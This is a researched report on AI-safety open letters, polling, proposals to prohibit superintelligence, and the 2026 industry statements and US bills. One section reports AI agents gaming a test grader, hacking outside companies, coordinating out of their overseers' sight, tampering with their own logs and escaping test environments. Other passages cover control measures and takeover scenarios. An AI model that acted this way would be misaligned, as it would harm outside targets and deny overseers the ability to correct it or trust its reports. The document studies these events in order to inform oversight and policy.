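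The forum post argues that the statement differs little from what Musk, Hassabis and Amodei already say. Musk and Hassabis had said they would slow down if they could, and Amodei had wished for more time. A prohibition would bind every company, so the usual objection that one company can't stop while its rivals continue is a poor reason to refuse this statement. Anthropic later gave that reason for dropping its pledge to pause. Better reasons for the executives to refuse would have been that they doubted anybody could enforce a ban, or that they wanted to build superintelligence, as OpenAI and Meta had both said they intended to do.

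Some of their employees did sign, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the institute's newsletter. None of Meta's leaders had signed the extinction statement.

At least five of the first 50 people on the center's list, in its January 2026 order, also signed the 2025 statement: Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Mostaque and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. This is a minimum because it includes only signatories whom the institute or news reports singled out. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, for example, names Zhang. The real overlap could be much larger. The list also shows how much the 2023 coalition depended on industry. Twenty of the 50 appear with a company that develops AI models, including seven with Google or Google DeepMind and five with OpenAI. Of those twenty, only Mostaque is known to have signed again.

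The newcomers were mostly from outside the field. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* led with Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, and noted the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed, as did Mike Mullen, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, signed alongside the evangelical leaders. In a newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and said the new statement built on the center's own 2023 statement.

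Signature totals are not much use for comparing the two statements. The center confirmed each of its roughly 350 launch signatories, whereas the Future of Life Institute invited the public to sign. The institute's pages also give different totals for the 2025 statement. The statement's site shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's list of open letters shows 134,015.

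### What the institute's poll found

The second condition, public buy-in, has no equivalent in the 2023 statement. The institute published a poll alongside the 2025 statement to show that the public had not bought in. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes this poll, an online survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

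Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples such as inventing new technologies and designing better AI systems. They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. That last point probably made some people more cautious.

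The main result was that 64% of respondents did not want superhuman AI under current conditions. The 64% includes about 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it, leaving roughly 34% who would allow it once developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Another 16% gave ambiguous answers, and 16% were content for development to go ahead, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

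In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute explained that the 64% included people who had answered "never". The launch announcement didn't mention this and described the whole 64% as wanting scientific agreement on safety first. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who supported fast, unregulated development from 100%. His 95% therefore includes people who gave ambiguous answers or weren't sure, and about 11% who would leave the matter to normal business.

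Other answers suggest that respondents tended to agree with whatever they were asked. While 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe, regulating AI "like software" ranked above the pause. People who work in AI favored heavy regulation most, yet 52% of them also supported unrestricted development.

Bryson Gillette found that people who knew more about AI were more worried by it. In the high-knowledge group, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the low-knowledge group. But respondents earned points on the knowledge test for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who had followed the warnings about AI would score well, so the test partly measures exposure to those warnings.

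The public did not distinguish much between threats either. Of those polled, 66% said extinction was a good reason not to develop the technology, and 66% said the same of uncontrollable AI, 65% of concentration of power, and 61% of the transformation of human society and values. The poll is decent evidence that most Americans, after reading a short briefing, opposed building superintelligence soon. It is weaker evidence of support for any particular law, and it does not show how a government would decide that buy-in had become "strong".

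### The argument over vagueness

The policy writer Dean Ball thought the 2025 statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He said somebody would build superintelligence anyway unless countries coordinated, and that coordinating would require a global body with essentially unchecked power, which he thought could be worse. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the text a "Stop AI" letter.

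Mowshowitz, who reported the exchange, was not neutral, since he had signed the statement. He thought Ball had offered only two options when there were others. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended vague statements of intent, arguing that people first establish that many of them care about a problem and then work out specific plans. He also questioned Ball's assumptions about what a ban would look like and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing.

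Ball wrote in reply that he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the conditions for lifting the ban, because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under an "until proven safe" rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had supported SB 1047, because he had assumed that the organisers included the conditions as a concession to people like Ball.

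Ball has a point, because anyone who wants scientists to show that superintelligence is safe must let them study it, and some of that research would probably make AI systems more capable. A permanent ban would avoid this problem, at least in theory. A reader of Mowshowitz's article raised a related difficulty by asking whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had met both conditions before people developed it.

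Tegmark replied to Ball that campaigners demanded a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball countered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Tegmark is right that people can reasonably oppose something before lawyers have defined it. But the comparison supports Ball once someone has to draft the law, because an inspector can check a child's age, while nobody can be sure before training an AI system how capable it will be.

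At the launch, Russell had offered a milder reading of the statement, as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," he said. In the same announcement, Tegmark said that experts "want to ban it". Each reading fits part of the statement. Russell's is close to a licensing system in which developers have to prove safety, which many people might accept more readily than a prohibition. The two men would probably not have to resolve the difference until someone turned the statement into law.

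### What an enforceable prohibition would require

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have tried to design a workable prohibition at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the 2025 statement and describes what it could mean in practice. The proposal addresses Hassabis's objections to a pause, including that it would need both monitoring and China's participation, but it has considerable drawbacks.

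The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its governing council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

The draft does not rely on testing whether a system is superintelligent. It uses the amount of computation in a training run as a substitute:

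- above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, nobody may train a model;
- between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the training;
- below 10<sup>22</sup>, there are no restrictions on the size of the run.

The ban would therefore start at a tenth of the computation that triggers the EU's extra rules, and a hundredth of California's threshold. It would also cover models well short of superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can already download, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system. They also want to stop before AI can automate AI research, which could happen well before superintelligence.

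A limit on computation gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years it would have fallen by a factor of 81, so a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, barely enough to need approval. Eventually, dangerous training might be possible on home computers. The agreement would therefore also prohibit some AI research, though its designers admit that banning research is "normally a bad idea".

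Inspectors would have to verify all this. The coalition would first find the world's AI chips by using sales records, intelligence agencies, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would initially need physical access to the chips to check whether owners were training new models or only running old ones. Governments would also interview researchers with the skills to break the rules, probably thousands or tens of thousands of people. If a country refused to comply, the coalition could use export controls and sanctions, and then unspecified stronger measures to disrupt its work.

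The ban could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse. These conditions make the statement's demand for scientific consensus more specific, but none of them covers public buy-in. The governments on the council would decide whether to lift the ban.

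All this supports Ball's claim that a workable ban would be much less pleasant to sign than the sentence. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would sacrifice useful technology, give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets and create openings for authoritarian abuse. On the last point, they argue that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. That reply is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since anyone who doubts it is coming would be accepting inspectors to prevent a dictatorship they consider unlikely.

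The MIRI design is one of the stricter possibilities. Mowshowitz would forbid only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. His rule would allow far more research, but an official would have to estimate that chance in each case. Scher and colleagues object to waiting because researchers can't reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and because they think a system dangerous enough to stop would be harder to control once it existed. They propose a gradual timetable, starting with transparency and confidence-building between countries, because they see no political will yet for the full agreement.

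Legislators have also begun trying to prohibit superintelligence. In September 2026, Alex Sobel introduced a bill to do so in the British Parliament, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced one in Congress.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute kept seeking allies outside the AI field. In March 2026 it joined other groups in endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026), published by a minor website called Intelligibberish, reports that the text came out of a private meeting in New Orleans that January and that more than 40 organisations and 90 individuals, including Bannon and Rice, backed it. It also reports that the declaration demands that superintelligence be banned outright and that AI companies be held criminally accountable.

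The Future of Life Institute's summary of the declaration describes a choice between two futures. In one, AI replaces people in more and more roles and power concentrates in unaccountable institutions. In the other, trustworthy AI protects dignity and liberty and strengthens communities. The summary doesn't mention extinction.

The organisations that endorsed the declaration would have been unusual supporters of the extinction statement. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's main federation of unions. The Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and several groups that campaign for children's safety online also endorsed it. So did ControlAI and Pause AI, which represent people who mainly fear losing control of AI, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had asked the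 European drafters to put fundamental rights on their list of risks. None of the leading AI companies endorsed it, and neither did the Center for AI Safety.

Most signatures on the earlier statements committed only the person who signed. An endorsement from a union or a church group commits an organisation with members, staff and often lobbyists, so it may be more useful when a legislature is considering a bill. Largely the same mix of groups had helped defeat the federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but that did not require them to agree on a new law.

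### What the clearer request cost

The extinction statement was influential largely because the people building AI had signed it. A chief executive who said that his own product might contribute to human extinction was harder to dismiss than a worried professor or activist. By asking for a prohibition, the institute lost the three executives whose signatures had been most persuasive. It also gave critics such as Ball a specific policy to attack, which the 2023 organisers had carefully avoided doing.

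Losing Altman's signature was a smaller loss than it may seem. He signed the extinction statement in 2023, but his company still opposed SB 1047, and nothing in the statement ruled that out. The superintelligence statement is much easier to break, because a signatory who helped a company build superintelligence without scientific consensus or public support would clearly violate it. It also gave legislators a request they could turn into a bill, although they had to supply nearly all the details.

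The 2025 coalition is broader more because the organisers let signatories object to superintelligence for different reasons than because the statement is precise. This allowed Bannon, Rice and the Duke of Sussex to sign together. The signatories did share an opponent in the AI industry, since most of them worked outside it and were not trying to build superintelligence.

In July 2026, Amodei and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies did sign a softer statement, which asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

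## Did the 2026 incidents bring the signatories back together?

Amodei and the company employees published their July 2026 statement a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked other companies. In 2023, people who feared losing control of AI had argued mostly from theory and small demonstrations, but now they had a real example. Leaders who had disagreed about SB 1047 began to describe the danger in similar terms.

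### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents worked together to cheat. They tried to trick the automated system that marked their answers, and divided the work of learning how to exploit it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that their targets included Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

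The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that this went on for two months before anyone realised. The agents also got into a cluster of OpenAI's computers and exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet. OpenAI called the episode the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

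Anthropic and Meta reported smaller incidents. Less is documented about Google, but it was one of four companies that gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a May 2026 report. METR recorded 44 incidents across the major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from test environments, made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

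### What the incidents were evidence of

The Hugging Face attack is good evidence of misalignment, because nobody told the agents to attack the company and they were pursuing something OpenAI had not intended. In METR's 2023 phishing demonstration, by contrast, a human had told the agent to steal a password. The Hugging Face attack was also a partial loss of control for two months, since OpenAI could hardly correct agents whose actions it didn't know about.

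But the agents were trying to get a better test result, and there is no sign that they wanted power or planned to keep running after the test. OpenAI had also set them hacking problems, so they were using the skills it had asked for, but on targets it had not assigned. Their behavior in that test doesn't establish how an agent would behave in ordinary office work. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions another reading, "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". If that is right, ordinary security rules might prevent most such incidents, whereas deeper misalignment would require changes to how companies train their models.

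The investigation could not settle the matter. OpenAI invited three researchers, two from METR and one working for Redwood Research, but limited their investigation to the week of the Hugging Face attack and let them into its offices for only a few days. They had far too much data to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacks, to analyze it. Hjalmar Wijk of METR called the AI analysis "very credulous", because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it. The investigators noticed no lies from the model, but weren't confident they would have caught any.

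One of them, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her alarm deserves some weight because she had studied the agents' behaviour closely, but the percentage is an impression that probably no one could check.

### The pacing letter

The July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatures at its release on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total passed 1,200 within a day or so. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full text. The table compares the statement's wording with that of the two 2023 warnings.

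| | Pause letter, 2023 | Extinction statement, 2023 | Pacing letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause of the danger** | A race to build systems that nobody understands | Not given | Automated AI research speeds up progress until people can't understand or control the resulting systems |
| **Harms named** | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control of civilization | Extinction | Loss of control, with no account of what would follow |
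| **Request** | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Make the risk a global priority | Develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace AI development |
| **Who should act** | AI labs, or governments if the labs fail | Not specified | The US government, by supporting an international effort |
| **When to slow down** | Immediately, for six months | Not specified | Not specified |

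The pacing letter is much more specific about the threat than either 2023 text. It names one route to disaster and doesn't mention terrorists, weapons, propaganda or jobs. Someone who feared only misuse would have had little reason to sign it.

The request is vague, though. "Tools" could mean inspectors in every data centre, as in the MIRI proposal, or a common form for reporting test results. The signatories did not commit to using the tools, set conditions for their use, or say who would decide.

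Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter, thought this was skilful. People could sign even if they doubted that it was time to slow down, and they didn't have to accept a particular view of the existential risks. Hendrycks had kept the extinction statement short for much the same reason, but in 2026 the organisers specified the cause and still got more than a thousand signatures from inside the industry.

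The softer request won over Dean Ball, who had attacked the superintelligence statement in 2025. By July 2026 he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, and he signed the pacing letter because he thought somebody needed a plan for slowing AI development, even though he didn't know whether it would ever be necessary. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed, although no Meta leader had signed the extinction statement. Summer Yue, the Meta safety director whose agent had deleted her emails, signed as well.

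OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, which neither had done for a statement calling for prohibition. But Altman and Hassabis aren't among the prominent signatories whom Fortune and Mowshowitz singled out, and xAI was absent. Mowshowitz cites a count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, that found 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. Senior staff were more likely to sign, so the letter is better evidence of what the companies' leading researchers feared than of what most employees feared.

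### A resignation and an essay

In early September Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control" (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, left and complained that AI companies were spending too little on safety.

Senior figures in the field publicly supported Coxon. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Giving up a job is better evidence of sincere fear than signing a letter, but it doesn't show that the fear is well founded.

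On 12 September, Amodei published his own warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack in July had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He conceded that the July attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

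He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this straight away.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

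Amodei also wrote that the idea of pausing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about misalignment. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but it doesn't address the pause letter's other requests, which included regulators, audits and ways to track computing power. In 2026, Amodei signed a letter complaining that the world still lacked the governance tools to slow down.

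### What the other leaders agreed to

Within days, Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all backed him. Zuckerberg supported part of the plan but rejected a coordinated slowdown.

| | Outside checks | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| **Amodei** (Anthropic) | Evaluators working inside each company | Limits agreed between companies, with government help, then between countries |
| **Altman** (OpenAI) | The same | Shared standards, without waiting for new laws |
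| **Hassabis** (Google DeepMind) | A standards body that tests models up to 30 days before release | The body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary |
| **Musk** (xAI) | Companies review one another's models before release | No specific proposal |
| **Zuckerberg** (Meta) | Independent evaluators | Each company slows its own work when safety requires it |

Amodei and Hassabis disagree about who should evaluate models. Anthropic would hire its own evaluators to watch models during training. In July, Hassabis had proposed a separate body, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. It would test for cyber and biological risks, ways around safeguards, and signs of deception. Testing would be voluntary at first and later be required for selling a model in the United States. Hassabis had complained in 2023 that nobody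 could monitor a pause, and this body would do some of that monitoring.

The leaders also disagreed about competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei wanted the government to permit companies to coordinate. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman replied the next day that OpenAI would welcome federal rules but didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting.

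Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) argues that Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed on the diagnosis, but that all four treated slowing down as a future possibility. That seems right, except that it credits Musk with more agreement than he expressed. He wrote only "Dario is right", without saying about what, and days earlier he had dismissed Coxon's resignation as staged. Musk is the only one of the four who had signed the pause letter.

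Zuckerberg thought companies already had good reasons to be careful, since customers wouldn't want agents that ignored instructions and companies could be liable for harm. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he pointed out Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months without asking anyone else to do the same. OpenAI had also stopped training its newest model for about two weeks. These examples count against the claim that no company can slow down alone. But both companies were fixing problems with their own models, and neither agreed to let its rivals get ahead for good.

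Some critics objected to the source of the proposal. The writer Dave Karpf agreed that a commercial race made the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei had partly answered this objection by calling on governments to make evaluators compulsory at other companies. But he also wanted companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime, and the objection applies fully to that part of the plan.

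The governments whose help Amodei needed were unenthusiastic. Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, while Chinese critics treated the essay as an attempt to hold their country back.

### The paper on an intelligence explosion

On 28 September, 22 researchers published a fuller account of the danger, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They included Hinton and Bengio, who had both called for a prohibition on superintelligence a year earlier, and Andrew Barto, one of the pause-letter signatories whom the MIT students had interviewed. The group also included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose companies were trying to build ever more capable systems.

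Chan and colleagues use *intelligence explosion* to mean AI speeding up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. AI systems that do research act like extra staff, and the better AI systems they produce act like a larger and faster staff, and so on. If AI systems reached expert level at roughly today's running costs, one leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

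Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues express this with a number, *r*, the returns to research effort once AI does all the research:

- if *r* is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the automated workforce grows, and progress fades;
- if *r* equals 1, progress continues at a steady rate;
- if *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as it stays there.

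The cited central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

Those are big assumptions, which the paper discusses openly. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If they need proportionally more of it as the largest models grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to settle this. Long training runs and tasks that AI can't do could also slow progress.

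The authors think people could lose control during an intelligence explosion because they would be less involved in the research, which would give them fewer chances to notice a problem and leave them with less of the expertise to fix it. A misaligned system could then corrupt the training of its successors. The authors cite the Hugging Face attack as an example of a different danger, agents getting past the measures meant to contain them. OpenAI had told those agents to work in isolation from one another, and the agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions. The authors suggest that more capable systems might keep running outside their developer's computers, where people would struggle to remove them.

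The paper also covers misuse. Faster progress would bring forward biological and cyber attacks and leave less time to prepare for them. A government or company with a large lead could also escape the usual checks on its power. Unlike the 2023 texts, the paper explains how these dangers are connected.

Its recommendations are less definite. It recommends that policymakers find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare society for its effects. It is most specific about the first, and suggests that governments consider requiring companies to report information such as the share of research done by AI and incidents involving internal systems. Hinton and Bengio could accept this as a step towards a prohibition, and Pachocki and Clark could accept it without agreeing to one.

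### The demand for practical measures

The Future of Life Institute had already grown impatient. On 24 September its president, Anthony Aguirre, welcomed the calls for pacing but said that "the urgency of our shared situation requires practical solutions". Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, wanted every country to:

- license AI systems, with companies guaranteeing that they are safe and controllable before development and again before release;
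- make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if it is significant;
- halt the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement;
- exclude companies that break basic safety rules from their markets.

His objection is fair to the pacing letter, which gave no government anything to enforce, but less fair to Amodei, because letting in outside evaluators is a practical measure, if a modest one. Aguirre's list has problems too. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very advanced system is controllable, so a strict licensing rule might amount to the prohibition his institute wanted anyway. Liability was also one of the issues that divided the 2023 signatories over SB 1047.

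The companies' leaders did become more specific that autumn. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asked for legislation with compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators. But Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", a position far from Aguirre's.

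Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding, so there should be limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes. Under their proposal, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it.

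They suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity is at least a number, unlike Anthropic's threshold for sabotage. But a model's skill at predicting text is weak evidence of whether it would deceive anyone. OpenAI therefore wanted other evaluations too, and proposed basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

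This was a smaller change than it may seem. OpenAI had already suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published eight days before the extinction statement, that developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year. It had also called for an international inspectorate. A year later it opposed SB 1047, which required neither. Altman's general statements have therefore been a poor guide to which binding rules his company would accept.

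The November proposals also limit different things. Amodei's speed limits would control how fast AI improves, and might eventually allow a system far more intelligent than any person. Altman and Brockman's main limit is on how far AI gets ahead of people, so a company could improve its AI quickly until it reached that limit. Both sides feared that people would lose control of AI, but a regulator would have to write quite different rules for each proposal.

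In early November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models despite their calls to slow down. A month later, members of Congress proposed the first federal bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

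## What divided them when Congress wrote bills in 2026?

Over six months, members of Congress proposed disclosure, audits, liability, licensing and prohibition, sometimes several in one bill. The draft SAFE AI Act, the first federal bill on pacing, came at the end of that period. Congress had passed none of the proposals by early December 2026, but the drafters had to settle questions that the July pacing letter had left open, such as who decides that a model is too dangerous and whether state law may be stricter than federal law.

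### The June draft and state laws

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that she came to support the bill because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

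Safety groups would have got something in return. The draft gave CAISI, the federal testing centre, a basis in law and authorised $100 million a year for three years, roughly ten times its reported budget. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, still opposed preemption, though neither disputed the danger. Carson called tying the hands of state lawmakers "a generational mistake", MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports. Shuler said she would applaud a serious effort to regulate dangerous AI.

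OpenAI wanted preemption. In a blueprint published two days before the draft, it proposed that Congress copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from adding to them, an approach the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes as "reverse federalism." OpenAI could therefore claim to support all three state laws while asking Congress to replace them. It treated the laws as a template for one national rule, while the safety groups treated them as a minimum, so the two sides could have opposed each other's bill even if they had agreed on how to define a catastrophe.

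### The FRONTIER Act

In July Trahan and Obernolte put the draft's safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as California does, with the same threshold of deaths, injuries or damage and a separate clause for a model that evades its developer's control.

Unlike California's SB 53, the FRONTIER bill covers help with a "cyber weapon". SB 53 had left out attacks that a hacker directs throughout, so the bill covers some misuse that the California law doesn't. FRONTIER also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls. The June draft had omitted deception, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. In about seven weeks, the sponsors had added provisions for both people who feared hackers and people who feared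 deceptive models.

A company's duties depend on its size:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly audit.
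- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and $10 billion of such spending must also retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to check its safeguards continuously.

The verification organisation has to judge whether the safeguards ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". Under this test, a company that expects its model to cure several diseases could use those benefits to justify a larger chance of mass deaths, and the auditor would have to put a value on both. Most people who would bear the risk have no say in the calculation.

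If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary can suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90, and renewing a final order requires a new finding. A company that defies an order could owe up to $10 million a day.

In exchange, states could not impose new obligations on developers for frontier transparency, audits or incident reports. Laws protecting children and rules on how people use AI would survive.

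Reactions were warmer than in June. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, praised the narrower preemption and the auditing rules, and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called it a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). ARI was less enthusiastic, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows.

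On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would override only weaker state laws. She also planned disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan had moved towards the safety groups and risked losing her Republican partner, Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes.

### Licences and speed limits

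Two more bills came out in the first days of December. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate. He had written in September that people had been telling him about an existential threat for years, and had backed independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). In the House, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released the text of the SAFE AI Act.

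| | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, November | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks the models** | Licensed private organisations | Licensed private organisations | Private organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Condition for release** | Company publishes a report | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Model meets government standards |
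| **Can the government stop a model?** | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Stricter state laws** | Blocked on transparency, audits and incident reports | Survive | Survive | Survive |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of these. It would let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and require a specified level of human oversight. They think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

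A limit on inputs is easier to write than a limit on capabilities. For instance, CAISI could forbid a company from using more than three times as much computing power on a new model as on its last one, then check the company's records. A limit on capabilities would be as hard to measure as Anthropic's AI-research threshold, and Congress would be leaving that problem to CAISI.

SAFE would also make developers liable when their models do something unintended to a third party. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well, and an investigator would not have to show that it killed anyone or cost a billion dollars.

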